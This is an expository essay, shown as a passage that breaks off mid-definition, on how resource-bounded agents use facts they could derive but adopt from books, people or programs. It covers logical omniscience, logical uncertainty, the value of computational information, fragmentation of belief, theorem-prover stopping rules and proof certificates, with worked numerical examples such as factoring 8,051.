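# How bounded agents use facts they did not derive themselves

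## Agents that cannot work out everything that follows from what they know

A surveyor looks up a logarithm, a mathematician cites a theorem without rereading its proof, and a program fetches a value that another program computed last week. Each uses a result that follows from things they already know or accept, and that they could have reached alone with enough time. A *bounded agent* has limited time, memory or computing steps for reaching a decision, so it often lacks that time. It can *derive* a result, by its own computation or search for a proof, or *adopt* the result from a *supplier*, which may be a book, a person, a program or another agent. Work on when and how to adopt results draws on logic, probability, complexity theory and decision theory. Much of it starts from a defect in the usual models of knowledge, which describe agents that already know every consequence of what they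 know and so have nothing to adopt.

### Is 8,051 prime?

Suppose someone pays an agent for saying correctly whether 8,051 is prime. The agent knows what a prime is and how to divide. The obvious method is trial division, which means dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes until one goes in exactly. The agent never has to go past 89, because a composite number always has a prime factor no larger than its square root, and the square root of 8,051 is a little under 90. The first 22 primes leave a remainder, but the 23rd, 83, goes in exactly 97 times, so 8,051 is not prime.

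Now give the agent a book with the entry "83 × 97" beside 8,051. One multiplication settles the matter. (An agent that happens to notice that 8,051 is 90² − 7², and so (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), hardly needs the book. What a fact costs to derive depends on the agent's methods as well as on the fact.)

The book could also offer less than this. It might merely assert that 8,051 is composite, leaving the agent with only its opinion of the book to go on. Or the entry might read "there is a proof that 8,051 is composite" without giving the proof. Unlike the first entry, this is a claim about what certain axioms can prove, so the agent must also believe that those axioms prove only truths before it can collect its money. If the book contains the proof itself (here the factorisation will do), the agent doesn't need to trust the book. Even if it deeply distrusts whoever compiled the table, it can still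 multiply 83 by 97, risking only the time it takes.

### Logical omniscience

Epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief, has trouble describing this agent. Its founding text, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), is Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*, which interprets knowledge through possible worlds. Agent a knows that A, written K_a A, when A is true in every world compatible with the information a has. 8,051 is composite in every world where the axioms of arithmetic hold. Under this definition, an agent that knows the axioms therefore knows that 8,051 is composite, even if it has not done any division.

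The general property is closure under implication:

if K_a A, and A implies B, then K_a B.

*Logical omniscience* is the assumption that an agent knows every logical truth and every consequence of what it knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives closure under consequence from two principles. The first, the rule of generalisation, is that if a formula is a theorem of the logic, then "a knows it" is a theorem too. The second, the axiom K, is that an agent that knows both A → B and A also knows B. So if A → B is a theorem and a knows A, then a knows A → B by generalisation, and therefore knows B by K. Generalisation is the main source of the problem, because it implies that the agent knows every theorem. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, lists seven closure conditions that are called logical omniscience, the strongest of which is closure under entailment.

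Hintikka saw the problem before he had a name for it. He wrote that nobody may infer knowledge of q from knowledge of p just because q follows, since "the person in question may fail to see that p entails q". He defended the logic by reinterpreting it. He argued that if q follows from what people say they know, their claim not to know q is "indefensible", because they could be persuaded to drop it by an argument they would accept. Jago shows that this defence fails on either reading. If the test is what the agent would in fact accept, closure under entailment fails, since some sentences are too long for any physical agent to parse. If the test is only that a proof exists, the defence just repeats that q follows from p, which nobody had denied. This seems decisive against the logic as an account of what agents actually know, but the logic can still be used more modestly, with K_a describing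 what is implicit in an agent's information.

Later repairs keep the possible worlds but loosen other parts of the model. In the 1970s Hintikka proposed "impossible possible worlds", which contain contradictions too well hidden for the agent to detect. The agent in the example may then treat a world where 8,051 is prime as possible until the factorisation rules it out. Awareness logic instead separates implicit knowledge, which is closed under implication, from explicit knowledge, which also requires the agent to be aware of the sentence. On this account, the book adds only to the agent's explicit knowledge. Both approaches allow the agent to learn from a supplier, but neither by itself measures the effort of detecting the contradiction or becoming aware of the sentence, and that effort is most of the problem for a bounded agent.

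Logicians are still working out how to model agents that cannot derive everything that follows from what they know. Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026), in *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, want a model whose agents derive no more than a real agent could, and no less than one could reasonably expect of them. They ask whether the agent grasps the topic of a sentence. William III of England, for example, had no concept of nuclear war, so he was ignorant even of trivial truths about it. But in their logic for not knowing whether something is so, an agent that grasps the topic of a logical truth is never ignorant of it. The agent facing 8,051 understands every word of the question but has not done the divisions needed to answer it, and their framework does not explain that kind of ignorance.

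### Proof and provability in arithmetic

How badly does omniscience fail? To answer that one needs a definite meaning for "follows from". A *formal proof* is a finite list of sentences in which every line is either an axiom or comes from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so that a machine can check it line by line. The notation for "PA proves A" is

PA ⊢ A,

where PA is *Peano arithmetic*, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Its axioms cover zero, the step from each number to the next, addition and multiplication, together with the principle of induction:

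if A(0), and A(n) → A(n + 1) for every n, then A(n) for every n.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* treats the axioms of Peano arithmetic (PA) as the normative standard for full arithmetic, while noting that they are not a description of how people calculate or advice on how to teach arithmetic. PA has a similar role in the theory of bounded agents, where it represents what a reasoner could prove given unlimited patience.

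Sentences and proofs are finite strings of symbols, so one can give each of them a code number. "The number n codes a proof of A" then becomes a statement about numbers, and PA can express it. The *provability predicate*, written as a box, says that such a number exists:

□A means "some number n codes a PA proof of A".

In this notation, a supplier can give the agent a bare assertion, A; a report that a proof of A exists, □A; or the proof itself, a particular n that the agent can decode and check. The agent cannot always use PA to get from □A to A, because by Löb's theorem PA can prove "if □A, then A" only for those sentences A that it proves anyway.

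No computable agent can be logically omniscient about arithmetic. For any computer program, some sentence of arithmetic is true exactly when that program halts. If the program halts, PA proves the sentence, because one can turn a record of the run into a proof. If the program never halts, PA does not prove the sentence (assuming, as nearly everyone does, that PA proves no falsehoods of this kind). So an agent that could tell, for every sentence, whether it follows from PA could also tell, for every program, whether it halts, and Alan Turing showed that no program can do that. More time or a faster machine would not help. An agent can list the theorems of PA one after another, and each will turn up eventually, but at every moment infinitely many are still missing, and the agent has no general way of telling a theorem it has not reached yet from a sentence PA does not prove. The question about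 8,051 is much easier, since at most two dozen divisions would answer it.

### Bounded rationality and degrees of belief

Economists met the same difficulty in explaining choice. Herbert Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, objected to an "economic man" who can calculate which of the available actions would serve him best. He wanted a kind of rationality that fits the information and computing capacity organisms actually have, and two years later he named it *bounded rationality*. His main proposal was to sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones and look for an action that leads only to satisfactory ones. A person selling a house might fix on $15,000 as acceptable and take the first offer that reaches it. Chess shows the logical side of the problem more clearly, because the rules already determine which positions are won. A player who knows the rules and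 sees the board therefore lacks computation rather than information. Simon had such players look for *clearly* won positions, and estimated from two middle-game positions that this cut some 10²⁴ possible lines of play to fewer than 100. Hertwig and Kozyreva read the paper as a rejection of logical omniscience. That reading fits the chess player better than the house seller, whose main problem is that nobody knows what the next buyer will offer.

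An agent that has not finished computing can still have an opinion. A *credence* is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, for instance P(A) = 0.4. *Conditioning* is the standard rule for revising a credence in A on learning B:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided P(B) is above zero.

Roughly one in nine whole numbers around 8,000 is prime. The agent sees at a glance that 8,051 is odd, does not end in 5, and has digits adding up to 14, so it is not divisible by 2, 5 or 3. Four in fifteen whole numbers pass these tests, including every prime of this size. Conditioning on this gives a credence of (1/9) / (4/15), or about 0.42, that 8,051 is prime. Suppose the agent then reads that 8,051 is composite, without a factorisation, in a table it believes is wrong about one in twenty primes and one in twenty composites. Its credence that 8,051 is prime falls to about 0.04. Multiplying out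 the factorisation lowers that credence to zero.

This behaviour is sensible, but strict probability theory forbids it. The theory assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, so an agent certain of the axioms of arithmetic must give the false statement "8,051 is prime" a credence of exactly zero before it looks at any table. The agent reached 0.42 only by treating 8,051 as if it had been drawn at random from the numbers near it. The statistician Leonard Savage objected in 1967, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that people who bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to obey the theory, even if the computing cost more than the prize. He suspected that any allowance for the effort of thinking would lead to paradox, but could not prove it. Later models do assign a value to facts that an agent could derive.

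I. J. Good made sense of uncertainty about a digit of π by imagining an accomplice who knows the digit but doesn't reveal it. One can be coherently uncertain about what the accomplice knows. The encyclopedia calls this a trick that changes the subject, which is a fair objection for digits of π. But an agent that gets facts from a supplier is in a different position, because much of what it has to reason about is what the supplier knows.

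### Why an ideal theory needs agents that are not omniscient

Researchers on *agent foundations* ask what an ideal but physically realisable reasoner would do, mostly with future AI systems in mind. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, describe a box with one input chute and two output chutes. Inside, a complex machine sends a ball dropped into the input to one of the outputs. Under standard probability theory, a reasoner can be uncertain about which machine is in the box, but once it knows the machine, it must be certain where the ball will come out. A real reasoner could have the complete blueprint and still not know. Soares and Fallenstein regard this as normal in practical reasoning, since working out the effects of a plan or a piece of software is the same kind of problem.

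Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, largely accept that ideals do not have to be achievable. They side with the theorist who defends an abstract model against a programmer's complaint that nobody could run it. But they worry that some idealisations remove the very thing under study. The best-known ideal agent, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, considers every computable environment but is itself uncomputable, so it has to stand outside the worlds it reasons about. A physical agent is part of its world and much smaller than it, so the world can contain other reasoners who have computed things the agent has not. An omniscient agent could learn nothing from a theorem in a book, so this idealisation cannot be used to study how agents use supplied results.

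Ordinary probability also can't simply be run on a computer because, as Demski and Garrabrant explain, no computable assignment of probabilities can be consistent with a theory as rich as PA. This follows from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which rules out any computable, consistent extension of PA that settles every sentence. Suppose a computable and fully consistent assignment gave every theorem of PA probability 1. We could then go through all the sentences in order and, for each one, keep either the sentence or its negation, choosing one that has positive probability together with everything kept so far. At least one of the two always does, and computing the probabilities precisely enough will find one. The sentences we kept would form a computable, consistent extension of PA that settles every sentence, contradicting Gödel's theorem.

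So some of a computable reasoner's credences must conflict with logic. Soares and Fallenstein suggest letting the reasoner entertain any assignment of truth values that looks consistent so far, and discard it when a contradiction appears. The agent can then entertain "8,051 is prime" until it tries dividing by 83 or opens the book. But simply starting from some prior and conditioning on each theorem as it arrives works badly. Demski and Garrabrant report that the credences swing about instead of settling, because the prior contains no fully correct hypothesis.

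The usual argument for obeying the probability axioms weakens too. An agent that obeys them is safe from a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that is certain to lose, but only if it knows all the consequences of its beliefs. Anyone who has worked out more of those consequences than the agent can construct a Dutch book against it. For example, an agent with a credence of 0.42 that 8,051 is prime will pay 40 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it is. A seller who has looked up the factorisation knows that 8,051 is not prime and will profit from every ticket the agent buys. Since no computable agent can rule out every such trade, Demski and Garrabrant suggest asking for protection only against bets based on consequences that are quick to compute. This is one of the ideas behind logical induction, which Garrabrant and others proposed in 2016.

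## Why a fact the agent could derive may be worth paying for

Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, use the following case to show that standard decision theory is incomplete. Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless John Watson correctly answers a difficult logic problem by noon. Noon is seconds away, and even experienced logicians need hours to solve the problem, but Moriarty has carelessly left the answer on a note within easy reach. Watson may obviously look at the note, yet standard decision theory implies that he may not, because looking takes a little effort and, by the theory's measure, gains him nothing.

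### Why the standard theory tells Watson not to look

Decision theorists measure what a piece of information is worth by its *value of information*. This is the difference between what the agent can expect if it learns the information before acting and what it can expect if it acts now:

value = Σ P(E) × (best expected utility given E) − (best expected utility now),

where the sum runs over the things, E, that the agent might learn.

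Suppose Moriarty's problem has ten possible answers, the right one gives Watson a utility of 100 and a wrong one gives him 0, and reaching for the note lowers his utility by 0.01. The right answer is number seven. This follows from logic alone, so any credences that obey the probability axioms give it probability 1. Only one term in the sum is then above zero, the one in which the note reads "seven". Answering "seven" is Watson's best action both before and after he reads the note, with an expected utility of 100 either way. The value of the note is therefore 100 − 100 = 0, and reaching for it would leave him with 99.99.

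A more realistic Watson finds all ten answers equally likely. He expects 10 from guessing and 99.99 from looking, so he should be willing to pay up to 90 for the note.

The standard calculation does not depend on how hard the problem is, so it assigns zero value to every logarithm table, every published proof, and anything else an agent could in principle derive. Elga and Rayo argue that there is still a sense in which looking is the smart thing to do for a person with Watson's abilities, even if only a logically omniscient agent is fully rational and Watson therefore ought to have been certain of the answer all along. They want a theory that captures this sense.

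Why not just drop the requirement of omniscience and let Watson have any credences he likes? Then nothing would stop him from being more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. We would like to keep the obvious entailments and let go of the rest, but Elga and Rayo show that no single set of credences can do this. Say that credences q *respect* an entailment from A to B when q(A) ≤ q(B). Now take a long proof in which each line obviously entails the next. If q respects every step, then

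q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ … ≤ q(Aₙ),

so q also respects the entailment from the first line to the last, however far from obvious that is. A repair has to change something else.

### Charging for computation

Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, change what the agent chooses. Instead of an action, it chooses a program (formally a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer program), and the program then picks the action. Running a program has a cost, which can stand for time, memory, the size of the program or the difficulty of thinking of it. The expected utility of a program M is

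Σ Pr(s, t) × u(s, t, O(M, s, t), C(M, s, t)).

Here t is the input, for instance a number to test, and s is a state of the world. O is the output the agent thinks M would give in that state, C is the amount of resources running M would use there, and u is the utility of getting that output using that amount.

If the input is the number 8,051, the best program prints "not prime" and stops, which takes almost no computation. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, explain that an agent may not choose it because the agent doesn't know whether this program or the equally fast one that prints "prime" is correct. To represent this uncertainty, they let s range over states that contradict arithmetic, such as one in which 8,051 is prime, or one in which a program halts sooner than it really does. The model thus relies on Hintikka's impossible worlds, but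 it also accounts for the computation each program uses, which Hintikka's worlds did not.

The *value of computational information* is then the ordinary value of information with programs in place of actions:

value = E[best expected utility of any program, given what the agent learns] − (best expected utility of any program now).

(Strictly, the "best" here is a supremum, because among infinitely many programs there may be no best one.)

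For example, suppose the agent must say whether a number below 2⁴⁰ is prime. A right answer is worth 10 and "pass" is worth 1, but a program that needs more than 2²⁰ steps, about a million, costs 10. What should the agent pay to hear of a program that always answers correctly in time? With that program it can count on 10, so the price depends on what it could manage alone. If someone drew the number at random from all those below 2⁴⁰, about 96 times in 100 it will be composite. The agent can then say "not prime" without calculating anything and expect close to 10, so the program is worth very little. If primes and composites are equally likely, Halpern and Pass put the agent's own best program at not much more than 1 and the value of the tip at close to 9. (This has to assume a penalty for wrong answers, since otherwise tossing a coin would already earn 5.)

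The main example is a safe that contains a secret number between 1 and 1,000. Learning the number is worth $1,000,000, and the safe's combination has 40 binary digits. On the standard view, learning the first 20 digits is worth nothing, because the agent still gives each of the thousand numbers a probability of 0.001, as it did before.

Now suppose the agent can choose only among programs that test at most 2²⁰ combinations. Without help, it can try at most 2²⁰ of the 2⁴⁰ possibilities, so its chance of success is 2⁻²⁰ and its expected utility is about 95 cents. Once it knows the first 20 digits, only 2²⁰ combinations remain and it can try them all. Its expected utility rises to $1,000,000, so the digits are worth almost the whole million.

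Half the digits would help the agent just as much if the combination were fixed by logic, like the answer to Watson's puzzle, rather than being a fact about a particular lock that logic couldn't reveal. Suppose the combination is the smaller prime factor of a number printed on the door. The agent's knowledge of arithmetic then already determines all 40 digits, but if it knows no better method than trying candidates, it is in the same position as before.

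Halpern and Pass also consider suppliers that answer questions. The *value of conversation* with an informant is

(best expected utility of any program that talks to the informant) − (best expected utility of any program that talks to a silent one).

Suppose an agent will receive 100 if it correctly guesses a number between 1 and 100 in one guess. On its own, its expected payoff is 1. If the informant will first answer seven yes/no questions, the agent can halve the range each time and always find the number, since 2⁷ = 128. Its payoff is then 100, so the conversation is worth 99.

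Another informant multiplies two large primes, sends the product, and reveals the number only if the agent sends back the factors. This conversation would also be worth 99 if computing costs were ignored. With them included, it is worth about nothing, because factoring large numbers is hard as far as anyone knows. The definition for conversations captures this difference because the agent must commit to a program before the conversation starts, so the computation needed to interpret the informant's messages counts against the conversation's value. In the definition for information, the agent picks its program after learning the fact. The stricter conversation definition is often the better guide for adopted results, since a proof has no value to an agent that can't spare the computation to decode its notation.

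The same framework assigns a value to a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic exchange that convinces a listener that a statement is true without revealing anything else the listener could not have computed efficiently alone. Halpern and Pass show that if an agent already knows the statement is true and has no doubt about how its programs behave, taking part in such an exchange is worth no more to it than a suitably faster computer.

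Halpern and Pass's later paper, *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014), describes a game that pays $2 for correctly saying whether a large number is prime and $1 for playing safe, but takes $1,000 for a mistake. Most people would play safe once the number is long enough, so they should pay at most $1 to be told the answer, however hard it was to find. But the paper concedes that the model does not count the computation needed to work out which program is best. The model therefore assumes that an agent that cannot tell whether 8,051 is prime can still compare all the available programs by their computational demands and chances of success. Halpern and Pass defend this assumption for players with long experience of the programs. Their 2011 paper also leaves open how an agent would compute the probability that a program halts within 10,000 steps. The model explains why Watson should look at the note,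 but it assumes that he can reason without limit about how to reason.

### Dividing one mind into fragments

Elga and Rayo's own repair keeps the probability axioms but gives Watson more than one set of credences. Their starting example is a crossword clue that asks for a six-letter English word ending in MT. One person immediately fills in DREAMT. Another is stuck, although she knows the word and how to spell it, and would immediately say yes if asked whether "dreamt" ends in MT. She has access to the information when answering that question but not when solving the clue. Elga and Rayo represent this in an *access table*, in which each row pairs a kind of choice situation with a probability function. An agent should maximise expected utility using the probabilities in the row for its current situation.

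In each row of the table, the agent has to respect the obvious entailments among the sentences it is attending to there. To be logically competent, it only needs each obvious entailment to show up in some row, whereas a logically omniscient agent would have all of them in every row. Elga and Rayo's example is Gottlob Frege, who understood the logical system he had invented but did not notice that it contained a contradiction until Bertrand Russell wrote to him and pointed it out. Frege could have derived everything in the letter, and each step was obvious once he attended to it, but he still learned something from the letter.

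On this account, an agent with a coherent probability function can seem unsure about logic because it is unsure what words mean. In some possible worlds people use "and" differently, so Watson can be unsure whether a long sentence expresses a truth without being unsure of any truth of logic.

Thinking then becomes a kind of learning. Suppose one of Moriarty's associates offers Watson a bet for £5 that pays £100 if a certain sentence about the weather is true. The sentence joins three claims with "and":

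- (sunny and not windy) or sunny
- not both windy and sunny
- (sunny and windy) or windy

Watson should buy the bet if his credence in the whole sentence is above 5%, as it might well be at first. But he can consider the sentence one part at a time. He finds that the first claim is true exactly when it is sunny and the last exactly when it is windy. The middle claim rules out its being both sunny and windy, so the sentence is a contradiction. At each step he conditions every row of his table on the small piece of logical information that has just become obvious, until his credence reaches zero and he declines the bet.

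Elga and Rayo say that an agent should choose what to attend to next by expected utility, as with any other decision. Looking at a note can easily be included among the options. They admit that this threatens a regress, because deciding whether to think itself takes thought, and the agent would have to decide whether to do that thinking too. At some point, they say, an agent must simply pick an option. They intend the rule as a standard that a theorist can use to judge Watson's choices from outside, and don't expect him to do the calculation.

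Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, argue that each fragment is still omniscient about whatever it contains. Suppose that within one fragment Watson knows a few premises and the rule that if "A" and "if A then B" are true, so is "B". The premises and the rule then hold in every world that this fragment leaves open. So does anything that follows from them in one step, and therefore anything that follows in two, and so on. Watson therefore knows every theorem that can be derived this way, and two premises and the rules for two connectives are enough to produce enormously complex ones.

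Bjerring and Tang consider three ways out and raise a problem for each. The first would be to say that no fragment ever holds both the premises and the rule. But a mind split that finely could fail to draw even trivial conclusions, and Elga and Rayo wanted to preserve competence. The second is that Watson might know particular instances of the rule without knowing the general rule. However, first-year logic students know the general rule and are not omniscient. The third is that the conclusion might not be salient, so the step to it wouldn't count as obvious. Bjerring and Tang ask how an agent could have S₁, S₂ and "S₁ and S₂" at the front of its mind, together with the rule for "and", and miss "S₂ and (S₁ and S₂)".

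I take the salience reply to hold up as a matter of logic.

Elga and Rayo's condition requires the connectives to behave normally only for the sentences an agent is attending to, and many agents who aren't omniscient meet it. But it leaves out the ordinary case of a student who knows the rule for all sentences and still can't work out what follows from it.

Another possible defence is that Watson, like the crossword solver, can access the remote conclusion in some situations but not others. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing*, a later article on the dispute, rejects this because Watson could then act on the conclusion in some situation, and for a hard enough theorem there may be no such situation. The article prefers to explain limited access by how a mind processes its representations. It borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, a machine with two parts that each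 register whether one of two input numbers is odd or even. Together the parts determine whether the sum is even, but the machine can't act on that until someone adds a third part that compares the other two. This can happen without beliefs being divided into fragments. The article offers this only as a direction for a solution.

Wolfgang Schwarz (2026), in *Logical omniscience*, also thinks the trouble lies in access. Schwarz describes explaining to a 10-year-old daughter why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when its digits add up to a multiple of 3 (the test that ruled out 3 as a factor of 8,051). A two-digit number with digits a and b is 10a + b, which is 9a + (a + b), and 9a is always divisible by 3. She couldn't have said at any step that it was new to her, and the explanation only made explicit what she already knew.

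Schwarz thinks fragmentation comes closer to this than impossible worlds do, but is still too crude. People can typically combine two or three facts and act on the result, but fail with seven or eight. Information may also be badly indexed or stored in a format that is hard to convert. Schwarz doesn't offer a model and isn't sure that a simple one exists. The lack of a model hardly matters for working out the value of Watson's note, since he escapes the bomb whether the note gives him new information or only makes old information usable, but it matters a good deal for predicting which facts an agent will need to get from others.

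### Theorems that remove worlds

*Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew, 2020) develops a proposal that the philosopher Ian Hacking made in 1967. It starts from the Dutch book argument, under which an agent is irrational if it would accept bets that together lose money in every possible world. If only logically possible worlds count, any failure of logical omniscience is irrational. Hacking instead counted every world that is *personally possible*, meaning that the agent has not yet ruled it out by observation, reasoning or any other means. An agent that buys tickets on 8,051 being prime hasn't ruled out the worlds in which they win, so its loss results from ignorance rather than irrationality.

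Learning a theorem rules out worlds that an agent had treated as possible. Pettigrew's example has three sentences, A, B and C, where C is "A or B". An agent that hasn't noticed how C is built has eight personally possible worlds, one for each way of making the three sentences true or false. Any credences in the sentences are then permissible, even a lower credence in C than in A. Noticing that C means "A or B" rules out four of the eight worlds, and the agent's credence in C must now be at least as high as its credence in either A or B, and no higher than the sum of the two.

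Suppose that its credences at this point are 1/4 in A, 2/3 in B and 3/4 in "A or B". Those three numbers fix a weight for each remaining world. If the agent then works out that A and B cannot both be true, it removes another world and scales up the rest in proportion:

| World | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both true | 2/12 | 0 |
| Only A true | 1/12 | 1/10 |
| Only B true | 6/12 | 6/10 |
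| Neither true | 3/12 | 3/10 |

Its credence in A falls to 1/10, in B to 3/5 and in "A or B" to 7/10. Pettigrew shows that an agent which plans to update in some other way exposes itself to a set of bets, some made before learning and some after, that lose money in every world it considers possible. The worlds can go because the agent completed a truth table or because a logic tutor told it the result, and the arithmetic is the same. (The rule does assume that the agent knows in advance what it might learn, which is harder when a supplier picks the theorems.)

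This account also explains when ignorance of logic is blameworthy. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that will update on it by conditioning and then choose its best action. Logical information isn't free, so Pettigrew adds a cost r. The agent ought to acquire the information if

r < Σ P(E) × (best expected utility given E) − (best expected utility now).

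The right-hand side is the same formula that implied Watson should not look, with only the set of worlds changed. With ten personally possible answers, the sum has ten terms of 1/10 × 100, which total 100. Subtracting 10 gives the note a value of 90.

Because r differs from person to person, a logic teacher who is unsure of a simple law may be irrational, while a new student who is equally unsure is not. An agent that could reason without time or effort should learn everything it can from logic, so omniscience is still a standard, but only for ideal agents. I think this is the most satisfying feature of the account.

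The weak point of Pettigrew's model is that it doesn't explain how a piece of reasoning rules out a world, which Pettigrew leaves as a separate problem for others. Schwarz's complaint about impossible worlds applies here as well. A poor chess player who overlooks a mate in two has supposedly left open a world in which the move was safe. But the player knew that the opponent's bishop could reach its square, so it is hard to say what would make the move safe in that world. Pettigrew can reply that the model needs only a list of which sentences are true in each world, and that is probably enough for working out prices.

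Philosophers of science found a use for logical learning much earlier, in the *problem of old evidence*. Astronomers knew about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it with his equations for gravity, and the explanation seems to support the equations. But if a scientist is already certain of the evidence E, conditioning on E cannot raise the credence of any hypothesis H, because P(H | E) = P(H). Daniel Garber argued in 1983 that in such a case the scientist learns that H entails E.

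Pettigrew sets this out in terms of worlds. A scientist who is certain of E already gives no credence to "H is true and E is false", so learning only that this combination is not the case would change nothing. "H entails E" therefore has to be a separate sentence with its own credence. Say that a scientist certain of E gives 0.3 to "H is true and entails E", 0.1 to "H is true and does not entail E", 0.2 to "H is false but entails E", and 0.4 to "H is false and does not entail E". Her credence in H is 0.4. When she learns of the entailment, it rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6. A supplied derivation can thus change an agent's opinion about gravity without any new observation, which makes the derivation valuable for any decision that depends on gravity.

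### When to stop a theorem prover

An agent that is part of the way through a derivation can also stop and act on what it has so far. Horvitz and Klein (1995), in *Reasoning, Metareasoning, and Mathematical Truth*, worked out how a theorem-proving program could do this. Their prover tests whether premises imply a conclusion by looking for a counterexample, a way of making the premises true and the conclusion false. It writes the premises and the denial of the conclusion as a list of clauses, each containing a few alternatives, and looks for a path through the list that takes one alternative from every clause without a contradiction. The conclusion follows if and only if every path ends in a contradiction.

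With 20 clauses of three alternatives there are 3²⁰ paths, about 3.5 billion, though a single contradiction can eliminate a great many at once. The more of them the prover has covered without finding a counterexample, the more likely it is that there isn't one. Writing p for the prior probability that the conclusion follows, and q for the probability of getting this far without a counterexample when it does not follow, Bayes' rule gives

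P(conclusion follows | no counterexample so far) = p / (p + q(1 − p)).

Horvitz and Klein ran the prover on 750 randomly generated problems of this size. 30% of the problems had no counterexample, so p = 0.3. In 80% of the others, the prover found a counterexample within the first 40% of the paths, so q = 0.2 at that point. An agent that has searched this far without finding a counterexample should have a credence of 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or about 0.68, that none exists. When they first sorted the alternatives with a simple heuristic, q fell to 0.08 and the same amount of searching justified a credence of 0.84.

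Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.68 in a conclusion, and that acting on it gains 100 if it is true and loses 150 if it is false, while doing nothing earns zero. The two options are equally good at a credence of 150 / (150 + 100) = 0.6, so if the agent has to choose now, it should act, and expect to gain about 20. If it can wait for a definite answer, it can act only when the conclusion is true, which raises the expected gain to 68. The difference, about 48, is the most it should give up for certainty. If finishing the search reduces its payoff by less than that, the agent should finish it before acting, even though its credence has already passed the threshold.

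By the same calculation, a reliable answer from a supplier is worth 48 or the cost of finishing the search, whichever is less. It may be worth even less if a little more searching would do nearly as well. Before the search started, certainty was worth only 0.3 × 100 = 30. The search so far has raised that value because it has brought the agent closer to the point where the two actions look equally good.

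Under Horvitz and Klein's stopping rule, an agent compares acting now with searching some number of further paths, allowing for any loss from delay. They warn against considering only the next path, because a single path will rarely change the decision. An agent that reasons this way may stop when another thousand paths would have been well worth searching.

Horvitz and Klein's method requires knowing the size of the search. In logic with "for all" and "there is", which arithmetic requires, the search space can keep growing as the search proceeds, and nobody can say in general when the search is 40% complete. They left that case to later research. Their figures also come from random problems, which may not resemble the theorems people want to prove.

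### Guessing, deriving, looking up and checking

A small example shows how these considerations combine. An agent has several possible actions, exactly one of which is right. The right action is worth V and the others are worth nothing. The action the agent favours is right half the time. Deriving the answer costs 30 and always succeeds. Looking it up costs 5, and the source is right 95% of the time. The source also supplies a proof, which costs another 8 to check. We assume that the proof passes exactly when the answer is right, and that the agent derives the answer itself if the proof fails.

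The expected values are:

- guess: 0.5V
- derive: V − 30
- look up and trust: 0.95V − 5
- look up and check: V − 5 − 8 − 0.05 × 30 = V − 14.5

| V | Guess | Derive | Look up and trust | Look up and check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | −20 | 4.5 | −4.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 70 | 90 | 85.5 |
| 190 | 95 | 160 | 175.5 | 175.5 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 970 | 945 | 985.5 |

At V = 100 the agent should look the answer up and trust it. When little is at stake, below about 11, even opening the book is a waste. Checking overtakes plain trust at V = 190. In general, if the source is right with probability a, a check costs k and a derivation costs d, checking is better than trusting once

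V > k / (1 − a) + d.

The agent should trust a more reliable source up to a higher V. It should trust a source that is 99% reliable until V reaches 830, but one that is 80% reliable only until V reaches 70.

With these figures, deriving from scratch is never the best choice for an agent that can check its source, because looking up and checking gives the same certainty for 14.5 on average instead of 30. An agent that can't check its source should ignore it and derive the fact once the stakes are high enough (V above 500), because deriving then beats plain trust.

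The cost of deriving also limits what a source can charge. At V = 100 the agent would get 70 by deriving and 95 from a free look at the source, so it should pay at most 25 for the look. Raising V doesn't help the seller much, because an agent that can always get the answer for 30 should never pay more than 30 for it. Watson can't derive the answer before noon, so the most he should pay is what the note gains him over guessing.

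These results depend heavily on the 95% figure. Using it assumes that the source's errors are spread evenly over the questions an agent might ask, and that the agent knows the error rate, which in practice it has to learn from the source's record. The figure matters much less to an agent that checks. If the source were right only 80% of the time, the net value of trusting it at V = 100 would fall from 90 to 75, while the net value of checking would fall from 85.5 to 81. If a check cost 2 instead of 8, checking would be worthwhile at lower stakes, starting at V = 70 for an agent with the 95% source.

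## Checking a proof that someone else found

On 18 March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden that measured 855,597 units on a mathematical map. Anyone with the map can add up the distances to confirm the length. Showing that no shorter trip exists was much harder, as Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* recounts. By June 2003 researchers had proved that every trip must measure at least 855,528 units. They closed the remaining gap of 69 units only in May 2004, after a computation that would have taken a single computer about 85 years.

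A *certificate* is extra information that lets an agent check a result with less computation than finding it would take. Helsgaun's itinerary is a certificate that some trip is at most 855,597 units long, just as 83 × 97 is a certificate that 8,051 is composite. An agent with a certificate can use a result from a supplier it distrusts. But the itinerary doesn't certify that Helsgaun's trip is the shortest, because it contains no information about other trips. A weak agent can safely accept a strong supplier's claims only if it can check them, and it can check many claims that have no short certificate.

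### Short certificates

Complexity theorists call a method efficient if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. *P* is the class of yes/no problems that an efficient method can solve. *NP* is the class of problems whose yes-answers have short certificates that an efficient method can check. More exactly, a set S of inputs is in NP if there is an efficient checker V such that

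- for every x in S, V accepts (x, w) for some string w of polynomial length;
- for every x outside S, V rejects (x, w), whatever w is.

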